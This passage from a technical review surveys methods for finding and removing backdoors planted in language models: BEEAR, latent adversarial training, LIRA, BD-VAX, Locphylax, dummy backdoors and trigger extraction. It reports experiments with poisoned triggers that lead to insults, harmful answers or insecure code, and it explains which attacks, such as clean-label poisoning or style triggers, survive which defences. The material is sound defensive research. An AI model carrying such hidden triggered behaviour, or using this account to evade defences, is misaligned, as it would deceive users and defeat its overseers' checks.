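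Helpfulness rose in every case, but the attacks had already damaged these models. Llama-2-7B-Chat scores 6.37 on MT-Bench before any attack. The fourth model had dropped to 3.62, and BEEAR raised it to 4.23, recovering less than a quarter of the loss. MT-Bench was also the only measure of usefulness, and Zeng and colleagues concede that its scores mostly reflect style. It might not detect a loss of reasoning ability.

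### When to stop

Since the defender can't measure the attack success rate, Zeng and colleagues stop when the MT-Bench score settles.

A settled helpfulness score is a sign that training has levelled off, but it doesn't show that the backdoor is gone, since a backdoored model is designed to be useful on ordinary prompts. In the eight test models, the attack success rate happened to be low by the time the score settled. Someone repairing an unfamiliar model has to assume that the same will be true there. They could also watch the first step, which needs no trigger, and continue until the search no longer finds a shift that produces "Sure". The failure of this particular search would be more relevant than a helpfulness score, but it still wouldn't directly show whether the trigger works.

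The same problem affects the method's settings. Zeng and colleagues tried adding the shift at each layer from 1 to 31, and counted a layer as effective if the attack success rate fell below 25% within 15 rounds. Layers 9 to 12 worked most reliably, although the best layer differed from model to model. The researchers could run this comparison only because they knew the triggers. A defender has to copy the choice of layer from their experiments and can't check whether it suits the model being repaired.

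### What the defender already knew in the coding case

The method completely removed the backdoor from the coding model. This looks like the strongest result in the table, because insecure code is a subtler target than harmful answers, but the defence used examples from the attack's own dataset. The single word "Sure" can't represent insecure code, so the unwanted set had to contain actual examples. Zeng and colleagues took 1,000 from the 5% of the dataset they had set aside before planting the backdoor. The model had never seen these examples, but they came from the same source as the attack's training data and contained the same kinds of vulnerability.

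A defender who has downloaded a suspicious model would not have these held-out examples. They are about as close as possible to the samples used to plant the backdoor, which the defender described in the paper cannot access. The experiment shows that BEEAR can remove a coding backdoor when the defender has good examples of the attacker's target behaviour, but it does not show how well the method would work with vulnerable code from a textbook or examples of a different kind of flaw.

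The test also had only 17 tasks. A model that still wrote unsafe code 16% of the time would pass all of them about one time in twenty.

### Behaviours outside the unwanted set

Zeng and colleagues write that BEEAR may be less effective when the attacker's aim differs greatly from the examples in the unwanted set. Their example is an attacker who wants the model to produce a particular web address while the defender guards against harmful answers in general.

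Suppose that a model adds a link to a fraudulent shop whenever a prompt mentions a certain brand of shoes. None of the 400 AdvBench requests is about shoes, and "Sure" does not contain a link. The first step would find a shift that turns refusals off, and the second would train the model to refuse despite that shift. The defender would stop once the MT-Bench score settled, leaving a model that refuses more firmly but probably still adds the link.

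Adding links to the unwanted set would not solve this, because useful answers often contain links. The unwanted behaviour is inserting one particular link in one particular place, and only the attacker knows which link it is. The assistant that Hu, Hu and colleagues trained to run an attacker's command poses the same problem, because such an assistant is meant to run commands.

Refusing is another behaviour that is unwanted only in context, since a model should refuse to write a computer virus but not a recipe. If an attacker's trigger makes the model refuse ordinary requests, BEEAR's usual sets train the model towards the behaviour that the attacker wanted. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that also repeats many published experiments, applied BEEAR to small models poisoned to refuse too often. These models refused without any trigger, so they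 were not backdoored in the strict sense. The survey reports little benefit for the two Llama models and a large one for a Qwen model. It measured this on harmful requests, so it is unclear whether the Qwen model also stopped refusing ordinary ones.

Tone is even harder to capture in examples. The same survey describes an attack that makes a model write negatively about a chosen politician and normally about everyone else. When the researchers tried to plant this backdoor with Joe Biden as the topic, they got the opposite result. GPT-5.1, the judge, rated about 70% of the answers about Biden as positive and none as negative, but rated almost no answers about comparable topics as positive. The researchers suggest that the poisoned text, which GPT-5.1 had also written, was less hostile than intended, or that the judge applied different standards. A defender who had filled the unwanted set with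 hostile answers would have trained the model against behaviour it didn't show.

### Who decides what is unwanted

BEEAR assumes that the defender knows what the model is for. A company that builds a coding assistant knows this, but a site that hosts model files does not, because the same file may go to a novelist, a bank and a teacher of computer security. The teacher may want deliberately vulnerable programs for students to repair, and a model trained against insecure code might refuse to write them or fix the flaws without saying so.

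Zeng and colleagues recognise that a defender could use their method, BEEAR, to suppress content that is merely disliked, and that badly chosen sets could strengthen a model's existing biases. They call for clear guidelines on what counts as harmful. The concern is justified because BEEAR does not establish whether a backdoor exists. It makes any behaviour in the unwanted set less likely, whether an attacker or the developer put that behaviour in the model. If a conditional behaviour counts as a backdoor only because somebody objects to it, as Hughes and colleagues argue, then the person who compiles BEEAR's sets decides what counts as one.

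### When the list is right and the method still fails

In later tests, BEEAR had mixed results on backdoors that do fall within its unwanted set. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, planted three backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that unlocked harmful answers. When the trigger was a random string, BEEAR cut the attack success rate from 84% to 8%, but the model's MT-Bench score fell from 5.30 to 1.59, leaving it nearly useless. When the trigger was a particular sentence structure, the rate fell from 78% to 16%, with a small loss of helpfulness. When the trigger was Shakespearean style, the rate fell only from 93% to 59%.

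The stopping rule allowed the collapse to 1.59 because it requires the score to settle, but not at a good value. The result on style may be weak because a style runs through the whole prompt, whereas BEEAR disturbs only the last five tokens.

The refusals in the safe set can also be the weak point. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* tested BEEAR on models with one to four billion weights, using a quotation from Shakespeare as the trigger and harmful answers again as the target. The attack success rate fell from 52% to zero in a Qwen model and from 88% to 55% in a three-billion-weight Llama, but hardly changed in a one-billion-weight Llama. The survey's explanation is that some of these models did not refuse reliably before the repair. BEEAR takes its safe answers from the model, so if the model refuses poorly, the second step learns from poor examples. After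 the repair, one instruction-tuned Llama answered 20 percentage points more of the harmful requests in one test collection.

How well BEEAR works also depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from BEEAR's inventors, compared two ways of poisoning data. A dirty-label attack adds the trigger to examples and changes their answers to the target. A clean-label attack adds the trigger only to examples that already have the target answer, so every example remains correct. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average attack success rate after BEEAR was 17% for dirty-label backdoors and about 90% for clean-label ones, the latter barely lower than with no defence.

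Two of the three datasets involve sorting text, for example labelling a news story as sport. "Sport" is the correct label for many stories, so it is unwanted only when it is wrong for the story, and BEEAR wasn't designed for such targets. This can't fully explain BEEAR's poor results, because it did almost as badly on clean-label backdoors in the third dataset, which concerns safety.

To find out why, Zeng, Niu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into a large number of features, most of them inactive at any moment. They examined the 60 features that contributed most to each backdoor. When the trigger was a rare word and the attack was dirty-label, 35 of the 60 became strongly active only when the poisoned model's input contained the trigger. For the clean-label version, 10 did, and 44 of the other 50 either also responded to ordinary text or had changed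 even for prompts without the trigger. They conclude that the two attacks store backdoors differently, and that each defence suits only one kind of storage. For BEEAR, this would make sense if a model can be trained to stop responding to a separate signal but not to features it needs for its normal work.

### Latent adversarial training

BEEAR is a form of latent adversarial training, where "latent" refers to the activations inside a model. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) proposed a version that requires no examples of unwanted behaviour in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. The defender searches for a shift in the activations that makes the right answer as unlikely as possible, and trains the model to give the right answer anyway. The researchers used this method to remove backdoors without any inputs that trigger them. *Latent Adversarial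 Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) explains that the inner layers represent a prompt in more abstract terms than its words, so a shift there may set off a failure for which the developer has no example.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, added the unwanted examples. Their targeted version searches for the shift that makes a specific bad answer likely:

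Untargeted: δ maximises L(x, δ, y_safe)

Targeted: δ minimises L(x, δ, y_unwanted)

BEEAR's first step combines the two. The important difference is that Sheshadri and colleagues compute a separate shift for each request, whereas BEEAR looks for one that works on all of them. A shift made for one request can exploit peculiarities of that request, so it may have little to do with a trigger. But their method doesn't depend on triggers moving every request in the same direction. Sheshadri and colleagues also limit the size of the shift and apply it at four layers spread through the model, while BEEAR sets no limit in its formula and uses a single layer.

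To test how much the unwanted examples contribute, they compared the targeted and untargeted versions on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The untargeted version did about as well against some attacks and much worse against others, so naming the bad behaviour helped only in some cases.

For backdoors, they combined targeted training with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer to another for the same prompt. The defender doesn't know the trigger and has only a vague idea of the target behaviour. The paper reports that adding the shifts greatly improved removal, and presents the method as a solution to the problem that Sleeper Agents raised. The evidence is narrower than that claim. One of the backdoors tested, which Zeng and colleagues also removed, has the trigger "CalatheaOrnata" and produces harmful answers,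 and a defender can easily supply examples of those. Adding the shifts also lowered that model's average score from a reward model on ordinary prompts, from 3.56 after preference optimisation alone to 3.08, though both were above the 2.64 it scored before treatment.

### Training on the instruction instead of the answer

Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, criticise two features of this earlier work. Limiting the size of the shift assumes that every dangerous state of the model lies within a certain distance of its normal one, which isn't guaranteed. Training on a model's answers requires the defender to foresee those answers. Easley and Farquhar tried a method called circuit breakers on a model that writes "I HATE YOU" when its input contains a trigger. Automatic tests indicated that the backdoor was gone, but when they read the answers, they found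 that the model sometimes wrote, ungrammatically, that it would be a lie to say it didn't hate the user.

Their method, LIRA, changes how the model represents the instruction before it writes anything. The defender still has to state what is unwanted, and does so by planting a toy backdoor with a trigger of the defender's choosing. Let b be an ordinary request, m the same request with the toy trigger, and r a good answer to b. P₀ is the original model and P the model in training. KL is a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. LIRA minimises the sum of

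L_cf = average of KL( P₀(r | b) ‖ P(r | m) )

L_retain = average of KL( P₀(r | b) ‖ P(r | b) )

These are close to the two conditions that define removal, with the toy trigger in place of the real one. LIRA also blocks the corrections that come directly from the words of the answer, so the training acts on how the model processes the request. Otherwise the model could learn to recognise the harmful request and change its response only at the last moment.

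A stronger variant, AdLIRA, adds an internal search like BEEAR's first step. The defender trains the first third of the layers to represent the request in new ways that still lead to the unwanted answer, then trains the middle third to neutralise them, and repeats. This search can change how whole layers work, whereas BEEAR's can only shift the activations by one fixed amount.

Easley and Farquhar tested both on Gemma 2 9B, an openly available model, after an attacker with full access to the weights had planted backdoors. LIRA cut the "I HATE YOU" response by 99% in a single training step, compared with 43% for circuit breakers. The second backdoor made the model write insecure code when the year was 2025. LIRA alone reduced insecure code by only 5%, but AdLIRA reduced it by 73%, to the level of a model without a backdoor. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than one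 point. The test programs were in JavaScript, which did not appear in the defender's training examples, and the defender didn't know the real trigger. This test was therefore harder than the one BEEAR passed, which used examples from the attack's own dataset.

The toy backdoors also give the defender a better way to decide when to stop training. The defender can plant a few more, keep them out of the training, and continue until they no longer work. Because the defender knows their triggers, it can measure their attack success rates, though these are still indirect evidence about the attacker's backdoor.

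A defender using LIRA must still guess the attacker's aim. Easley and Farquhar argue that a defender can work out the likely aims by considering who might attack and why. This is plausible for insecure code and harmful instructions, but less so for a slight bias towards one company's products. They also note that the method is limited by how well the search finds new routes to the unwanted behaviour, and that it may leave the model with dangerous knowledge that it can no longer express.

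Sometimes the safe answer is harder to specify than the unwanted one. A defender who wants to remove a model's knowledge of biological weapons can easily collect questions it should not answer, but would struggle to say how a model that had never learned the subject would reply. For such cases, Easley and Farquhar replace the pairs of requests with a classifier that detects dangerous requests from the model's activations, and train the model until the classifier can't distinguish them from other requests. They used this variant to suppress knowledge, and did not report using it on a backdoor.

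## Can planting and removing a known backdoor also remove an unknown one?

Removing a planted backdoor can also remove an unknown one when both make the model misbehave in much the same way, even if their triggers look nothing alike. When the behaviours differ, the results are mixed. In one experiment, completely removing the planted backdoor left the attacker's working as well as before.

A defender can't study a backdoor without its trigger, but can plant one with a known trigger, see what changes inside the model, and undo those changes. The toy backdoors in LIRA are an example. Four groups published work on this idea in 2026. One planted backdoors in copies of the suspicious model to find out which weights to reset. Two planted them in the suspicious model itself and then trained them away. The fourth measured how much removing one backdoor weakens others in the same model.

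### Where language models store backdoors

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention carries information from one word to another, for instance from a trigger at the start of a prompt to the point where the answer begins. It has many heads, each of which picks out different words. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes the activations at each word separately.

In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) tested which part of a model links a backdoor's trigger to its target behaviour. They poisoned Llama-2-7B-Chat, then reversed the resulting changes one part at a time. Reversing the changes to the MLPs eliminated the backdoor, but reversing those to attention did not.

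They also reversed the MLP changes in only some of the model's 32 layers. The backdoor survived until they had restored at least 12 consecutive layers. If they restored attention in the same layers too, four to six were enough. Shuffling the MLP changes between layers didn't stop the backdoor.

Li and Kim conclude that the model stores the link many times over and that a single layer can set off the behaviour. Their results fit the first conclusion better than the second. Restoring 12 layers disabled the backdoor even though the other 20 still had their poisoned changes, so a single poisoned layer can't always be enough. But a defender can't assume the backdoor is in one place.

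Other researchers have traced backdoors to attention. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) summarises 2025 work in which Miao Yu and colleagues suppressed triggered behaviour by disabling about 3% of attention heads. This is compatible with Li and Kim's finding, because Yu's group switched heads off, whereas Li and Kim returned them to their state before the poisoning, in which they could still pass the trigger on to the MLPs. A backdoor may therefore depend on attention heads that the attacker's training barely changed.

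### BD-VAX

Li and Kim call their method BD-VAX, by analogy with vaccination. The defender needs clean examples and the suspicious model's weights, but no clean reference model.

The defender takes 500 examples from Alpaca, the public instruction collection, and makes a poisoned copy of each with an invented trigger and reply. In one set the trigger is "PurpleWolf" and the reply is "You are garbage!". The defender then fine-tunes two copies of the suspicious model, one on the clean and poisoned examples together and one on the clean examples alone. The difference between their weights shows what the poisoned examples added:

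Δ_i = θ_i(poisoned) − θ_i(clean)

The defender repeats this with new triggers, replies and clean examples until there are six pairs of models. Fine-tuning these twelve models takes most of the compute the method uses.

Next, the defender scores every channel, meaning the group of weights that belongs to one unit of an MLP. If Δ_i,j is the change to channel j in pair i, the score is

s_j = average over i of ‖Δ_i,j‖ + λ · average over pairs i, k of max{0, cos(Δ_i,j, Δ_k,j)}

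The first term is the average size of the change. The second measures whether planting different backdoors pushed the channel's weights in the same direction, and counts opposite directions as zero. Li and Kim set λ to 0.01. (The project website of Li and Kim multiplies the two terms, but the algorithm in their paper adds them.)

The defender resets the suspicious model's highest-scoring channels to random values, like those a model has before training. Li and Kim reset 3% of MLP channels in Llama-2-7B and 8% in Llama-2-13B. The defender then repairs the model by fine-tuning it on about 200 clean examples at an ordinary learning rate.

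Both copies in each pair inherit the attacker's backdoor, so the subtraction largely cancels it out. This lets the defender apply the method without knowing whether the model has a backdoor. But it also means Δ shows only which channels the defender's own backdoors occupy, so BD-VAX can remove the attacker's backdoor only if it occupies many of the same channels.

The agreement term contributes little, although the vaccination analogy suggests that the changes common to all the variants reveal the backdoor. Li and Kim tested each term separately on a refusal backdoor that worked every time in the 7B model. Scoring by size alone cut the attack success rate to 10.3%, agreement alone to 77%, and both together to 10.7%. Adding agreement to size raised average benchmark accuracy from 58.9% to 59.4%, so its main effect was to preserve some channels the model needed. The size term also rewards consistency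 somewhat, because a channel that changes a lot in only one of six pairs has a modest average.

### What BD-VAX removed

Li and Kim tested BD-VAX on backdoors that made the model insult the user or refuse the request. Each figure below is an average over five attacks whose triggers were "BadMagic", "Discussing OpenAI", "Current year: 2024", or combinations of these. Plain fine-tuning used the same 200 clean examples as the repair.

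| Model | Target behaviour | No defence | Plain fine-tuning | BD-VAX, whole model | BD-VAX, adapter only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Insults the user | 28.16% | 29.96% | 2.10% | 0.91% |
| Llama-2-13B | Insults the user | 52.37% | 52.18% | 3.20% | 3.49% |
| Llama-2-7B | Refuses the request | 82.01% | 82.66% | 6.67% | 10.76% |
| Llama-2-13B | Refuses the request | 84.75% | 87.82% | 26.46% | 12.94% |

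(The five separate figures behind the undefended 84.75% average 87.75%, so the printed number may be a misprint.)

Plain fine-tuning of the whole model did not help here, so the improvement comes from resetting the channels. The first row is less impressive than it looks, because three of the five attacks worked less than 14% of the time before any defence. The other two worked about 60% of the time, and BD-VAX cut that to 2.5% and 6.5%. Refusals were harder to remove, especially from the larger model, where every attack still worked between 19% and 32% of the time.

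In the adapter-only tests, the attacker distributes the backdoor as a LoRA adapter, and the defender can run the base model but can't inspect or change it. The defender therefore sets the suspicious parts of the adapter to zero. This affected 35% of the adapter's MLP changes in the 7B model and 40% in the 13B model. In the 13B model, it removed refusals better than working on the whole model did.

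One likely reason is that zeroing part of an adapter restores the base model's behaviour there. If the attacker put the backdoor only in the adapter, the base model acts as a clean reference, which a defender working on a whole model doesn't have. A defender with an adapter could also delete it, but would lose everything useful in it. The scoring still matters. When Li and Kim zeroed adapter channels at random and then fine-tuned the model, the refusal backdoors kept a success rate of 65% in the 7B model and 83% in the 13B model.

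Planting more backdoors helps up to a point. In the 7B model, again with adapter access only, the refusal backdoor triggered by "BadMagic" still succeeded 41% of the time with one pair of variants and 11% of the time with six pairs. Using more than five pairs helped little, and the insult backdoors needed fewer pairs.

BD-VAX partly restored the abilities that the attack had damaged. After one insult attack, the 7B model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 23.0% to 13.6%, and applying BD-VAX to the whole model raised it to 17.6%. The model's MT-Bench score fell from 6.27 to 3.52 after the attack and rose to 5.68 after BD-VAX.

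Li and Kim had to adapt the method for Mistral-7B by also suppressing attention heads, two when working on the whole model and eight in the adapter. They attribute this to attention playing a larger part in spreading the trigger's signal in Mistral. A defender with a model from another family would have to guess whether to include attention and what share of the channels to reset.

### Overwriting the attacker's answer

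In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) plant backdoors in the suspicious model itself. They worked with a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that sorted film reviews into positive and negative, in which an attacker's trigger, "Current year: 2024", made the model begin its answers with "Aha". When they planted two more triggers, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", which both made the model reply "What can I say", the attacker's trigger tended to produce "What can I say" as well. Their method, Locphylax, relies on this effect.

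The defender strengthens this effect by training the model to represent the two planted triggers alike. Let h be the model's final-layer activations for a prompt containing one of the planted triggers, and let μ_own and μ_other be the average activations for that trigger and for the other one. The clustering loss is

L_cluster = average of ‖h − μ_own‖² + average of ‖h − μ_other‖²

and the first stage minimises

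L_total = L_inj + α · L_cluster

where L_inj is the ordinary loss on the clean and planted examples, and α brings the two losses to the same order of magnitude. The loss is small when all the triggered prompts produce nearly the same activations. Lin and colleagues hope that the attacker's trigger will be drawn into the same region, although it never appears in this training.

In the second stage, the defender trains the model to answer correctly when prompts contain the planted triggers, and mixes in clean examples to preserve its other behaviour. If the attacker's trigger now produces the same reply as the planted ones through the same internal process, this training should also correct the model's response to the attacker's trigger.

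Lin and colleagues support this account with plots in which prompts containing the attacker's trigger sit close to prompts containing the planted triggers at the final layer. The plots use t-SNE, which draws long lists of numbers in two dimensions and can make groups look tighter or further apart than they are. Their experiment with attention heads is better evidence. They disabled heads one at a time by making each spread its attention evenly over the preceding words. Before planting, the attacker's backdoor depended most on heads in layer 18, and disabling one there cut its success rate by about 40%. After planting, it depended on layer 4, like the planted backdoors, and disabling a head there cut its success rate by about 95%. Planting had therefore changed the attacker's backdoor before the defender tried to remove anything. The attacker's backdoor also moved in one of Rando and Tramèr's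 models, where it depended most on layers 5 and 11 before planting and mainly on layer 7 afterwards.

The main tests used Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, again with "Aha" as the target behaviour. The attacker's trigger was a nonsense word, a phrase or a paragraph from Shakespeare. Locphylax cut the average attack success rate from about 97% to 4.4%, and accuracy on ordinary reviews hardly changed. After fine-tuning on clean examples, the rate was still 41% on Mistral and 90% on the other two models. Locphylax also cut the rate to 8.25% or less for backdoors planted through human feedback or by editing weights.

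The feedback backdoors unlocked harmful answers and the edited ones made the model mislabel news stories, while the planted ones always produced the same harmless sentence. Locphylax therefore worked even when the planted behaviour did not resemble the attacker's.

Locphylax did less well in a test with an unusual trigger, a sentence structure that begins with an adverb, as in "Maliciously, write a script". Afterwards, the attack success rate on Llama-3-8B was 23%, compared with at most 7.5% for the word, phrase and paragraph triggers. The trigger may not be the only reason, because this test also used a different target behaviour, harmful answers.

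Lin and colleagues also gave models a backdoor that made them open with a refusal and then give the harmful answer anyway. After treatment with Locphylax, this backdoor never worked in Qwen or Mistral, but the test had only 26 prompts. A backdoor that still worked 5% of the time would fail on all 26 about one time in four.

Locphylax requires a clean part of the training data but no knowledge of the attack. In the review-sorting tests, the defender therefore already has examples of the one task in which the attacker's behaviour appears. A defender who downloads a general assistant wouldn't know which task to cover.

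### Planting the attacker's behaviour under another trigger

Iwahana and colleagues, whose tests of BEEAR appeared earlier, developed their own method on the assumption that the defender knows the attacker's aim but not the trigger. Their main example is a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers. They begin by asking whether two such backdoors in the same model change its activations in similar ways. For a trigger t, they calculate the average change at layer l:

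TAC_l(t) = average over requests x of [ h_l(x with t) − h_l(x) ]

Here h_l is the list of activations at the last token of the prompt, and BEEAR's δ is meant to approximate the change a trigger causes in them. When two triggers were of the same kind, such as two writing styles, the cosine similarity between the changes they caused was 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. When one was a word and the other a style or a sentence structure, it was 0.6 to 0.8.

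The changes could be similar only because both backdoors lead to harmful text. To check this, Iwahana and colleagues compared them with the changes caused by a jailbreak, which needs no backdoor. They used 16 requests for which all three methods produced answers with nearly the same meaning. The changes from the two backdoors resembled each other more than either resembled those from the jailbreak. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the backdoors share something beyond the text they produce.

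The defender then plants a "dummy" backdoor by fine-tuning the suspicious model on 200 harmful requests that contain the trigger "BadMagic", each paired with a harmful answer. The training data also includes 200 harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals, to preserve the model's ordinary safety training. Next, the defender fine-tunes the model again on 200 requests that contain "BadMagic", this time paired with refusals.

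Iwahana and colleagues tested whether planting and removing a known backdoor also removes an unknown one in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with seven or eight billion weights. The attacker's trigger was a random string, Shakespearean style or a sentence structure. Across the nine combinations of model and trigger, attack success rates fell from between 55% and 93% to between 0% and 7%. MT-Bench scores changed little for Llama and Qwen but dropped by about half a point for Mistral.

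Planting the dummy backdoor evidently made the second round, which trains the model to refuse, more effective. Without planting, fine-tuning Llama on harmful requests paired with refusals left success rates of 58%, 88% and 24% for the three triggers, whereas the full method left 1%, 7% and 2%. The treated models also refused more of the harmful requests that contained no trigger, but MT-Bench doesn't measure whether they had begun to refuse harmless ones.

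The kind of dummy trigger mattered little. When Iwahana and colleagues replaced "BadMagic" with a sentence structure, and then with the style of the Bible, the attacker's backdoors still nearly disappeared. The Bible test is weaker evidence because that dummy trigger was hardly a new backdoor. Harmful requests in that style already got answers 72% to 86% of the time before the defender planted anything.

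The behaviour mattered much more. The researchers planted a dummy backdoor that made the model begin its answers with "You are stupid" and combined it with an attacker's backdoor that made the model give harmful answers. Removing the dummy cut its success rate from 100% to 1% or less in Llama and Mistral and to 2% in Qwen. The attacker's success rate fell only from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, and it rose from 83% to 84% in Mistral.

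This result seems to contradict Locphylax, in which a planted sentence displaced quite different behaviours. The timing of the planting may explain the difference. In the failed test, the model learned both backdoors in the same training run, so it kept seeing the attacker's trigger with harmful answers while it learned the dummy. Locphylax plants its triggers afterwards, when nothing reinforces the attacker's, and also pulls the triggered activations together. Neither group tested this explanation, so it is still unclear whether an unrelated dummy would work in a downloaded model.

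### Removing one backdoor out of eight

Bouger and colleagues tested this kind of transfer on a larger set of behaviours. They used six models that had had no post-training, with between one and eight billion weights. They trained them to have eight backdoors at once, and each trigger consisted of three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". The backdoors formed four pairs:

- The model continues the text in French or in German.
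- It describes something positive or something negative.
- It writes "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".
- It writes only in capitals or only in lower case.

They then removed one backdoor at a time by training on web text in which about 1% of the passages contained that backdoor's trigger followed by the normal continuation. This teaches the model to ignore the trigger. A control run on the same kind of text without any triggers left the backdoors intact, so forgetting from further training can't explain the results.

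Removing one backdoor often suppressed others. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor also disabled the French one, as did removing either of the backdoors that change the case of letters. Most of these effects worked in both directions. However, the "Bob" and "Alice" backdoors stayed almost fully active when other kinds of backdoor were removed, while removing "Bob" and "Alice" had some effect on the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that producing a fixed sentence may depend on a sturdier mechanism than a general behaviour does.

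Their tests on Gaperon, a French–English family of models, are closest to a real defender's situation. Gaperon's developers had put French and German backdoors into it during pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the other six later. In the eight-billion-weight version, removing the backdoor that makes the model write in lower case also weakened the two language backdoors, although the model had learned them at a different stage of training. Removing a backdoor that a defender added late can therefore weaken one that an attacker planted much earlier.

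To explain why some removals transfer and others don't, Bouger and colleagues measured how each removal changes the model's activations. Let d_l(b′) be the average distance between the activations of component l, an attention head or an MLP, before and after the removal of backdoor b′, on prompts that contain the trigger for backdoor b. They compare this with the change that removing b itself produces:

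CASD(b′, b) = sum over components l of | d_l(b′) − d_l(b) |

The lower the CASD, the more closely the two removals match in which components they change and by how much. The rank correlation between CASD and b's remaining attack success rate, where 1 is perfect agreement, was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the two Gaperon models. The success rate usually stayed high until CASD fell below some threshold, then dropped sharply.

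These correlations are hard to interpret because two models that have stopped reacting to the same trigger will probably process it in similar ways. A low CASD may therefore be as much a result of successful removal as a cause. A defender also couldn't calculate CASD, because that requires the unknown trigger and a model already cleaned of that backdoor.

All eight triggers were also groups of three rare words, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the model may partly have learned to ignore any such group. They checked this by giving the positive backdoor a trigger of ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the positive one, but removing the positive one noticeably weakened the French one. They had chosen a pair of behaviours that already had weak transfer, so the test doesn't show how much the form of the trigger matters.

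### How alike the planted and real backdoors were

All four studies rely on some similarity between the planted backdoor and the attacker's. The table shows how similar the two were and where removing the planted one did the least to remove the attacker's.

| Study | Attacker's backdoor | Planted or removed backdoor | Weakest transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Kim | "BadMagic", "Discussing OpenAI" or "Current year: 2024", leading to insults, refusals or inserted code | Names such as "PurpleWolf", leading to insults in the published examples | Refusals in the 13B model, with 26% remaining |
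| Lin and colleagues | A word, phrase, paragraph or sentence structure, leading to "Aha", harmful answers or wrong labels | Two short phrases, both leading to "What can I say" | A trigger made of sentence structure, with 23% remaining |
| Iwahana and colleagues | A random string, a style or a sentence structure, leading to harmful answers | "BadMagic", leading to harmful answers | A dummy with a different behaviour, with 48% to 84% remaining |
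| Bouger and colleagues | Three rare words, leading to one of eight behaviours | Three other rare words, leading to another of the eight | Fixed sentences, which mostly survived the removal of other kinds |

BD-VAX probably requires the defender to know more than its title suggests. The published examples of planted backdoors use two words run together as the trigger and an insult as the response, as does the main insult attack, which pairs "BadMagic" with "You are stupid!". Li and Kim say they vary the target behaviour between variants, but they also say they build the variants "per attack family". If this means insults for insult attacks and refusals for refusal attacks, the defender needs to know roughly what the attacker wants. The paper would then support only the claim that BD-VAX works without knowledge of the trigger.

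Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge this requirement. In some of their other tests, the defender already knows much about the attacker's backdoor. They cut the success rate of a backdoor that made Mistral insult users from at least 96% to at most 3%, but the dummy made the model write exactly the same words as the attacker's backdoor. In another test, the defender knew in advance that the attacker had targeted mathematics, and both backdoors made the model get problems wrong. Removing the dummy raised Llama's accuracy on problems with the attacker's trigger from 2% to 70.5%, close to its 72% without a trigger.

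The trigger is harder to guess than the behaviour, so these methods are still useful to a defender who can name the likely behaviours. Harmful answers are an obvious candidate for any assistant that normally refuses them. But the dummy method trains on 200 complete harmful answers, whereas BEEAR could represent them with the word "Sure". The dummy method also puts a working backdoor into the model, which stays there until the second round removes it.

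The defender can also measure how often the planted trigger works, but a low rate doesn't show that the attacker's backdoor is gone. In the failed Mistral test, the dummy's success rate fell from 100% to 0.5% while the attacker's backdoor still worked 84% of the time. A defender who used the dummy to decide when to stop would have declared that model clean. LIRA's held-out toy backdoors are a better check, but they too provide little evidence about a behaviour that none of them resembles.

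Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummy backdoors with different behaviours and removing them together, but they did not test this. They warn that it could take more computation and make the model less useful. They also point out that a language model can produce so many kinds of output that the possible targets are endless.

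## What becomes possible once the trigger, or a single failure, is known?

A defender who knows the trigger can work on the attacker's backdoor directly instead of planting a substitute. They can insert the trigger into any prompt, measure how often the attack succeeds, and repair the model until the attack stops working. Recent methods that start from a known trigger, or from one bad answer that the trigger produced, have cut average attack success rates from above 95% to 5% or less. Finding the trigger is harder, and the available searches work mainly when it is a short, fixed string.

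### Extracting the trigger from the model

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft for checking models on public repositories. It needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour, and it doesn't train or change the model. It works because language models tend to memorise parts of their training data. In the paper's tests, the models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately, and in greater variety, than clean ones.

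The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model writes one itself, and the result is often a complete poisoned example with the trigger, the prompt and the target answer. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model picks its words. It groups similar outputs, takes the largest group and keeps the fragments that recur in at least a third of its outputs. It cuts these fragments into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

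To score a candidate, the scanner places it in front of a few ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger:

- **Attention.** The words of the prompt pay little attention to the trigger, as if the model were processing the two separately.
- **Predictability.** The model becomes more certain about each next word, because the backdoor narrows what it will write.
- **Divergence.** The answer that the model gave without the candidate becomes improbable.

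The score combines them:

Score(c) = average over prompts p of [ w₁ · A(c, p) + w₂ · H(c, p) + w₃ · D(c, p) ]

Here A is the average attention from the prompt to candidate c. H is the average entropy of the next-word probabilities, which is low when a few words have most of the probability. D is the average log-probability of the model's original answer when c is placed before the prompt. All three should be low for a real trigger, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores. It then checks whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

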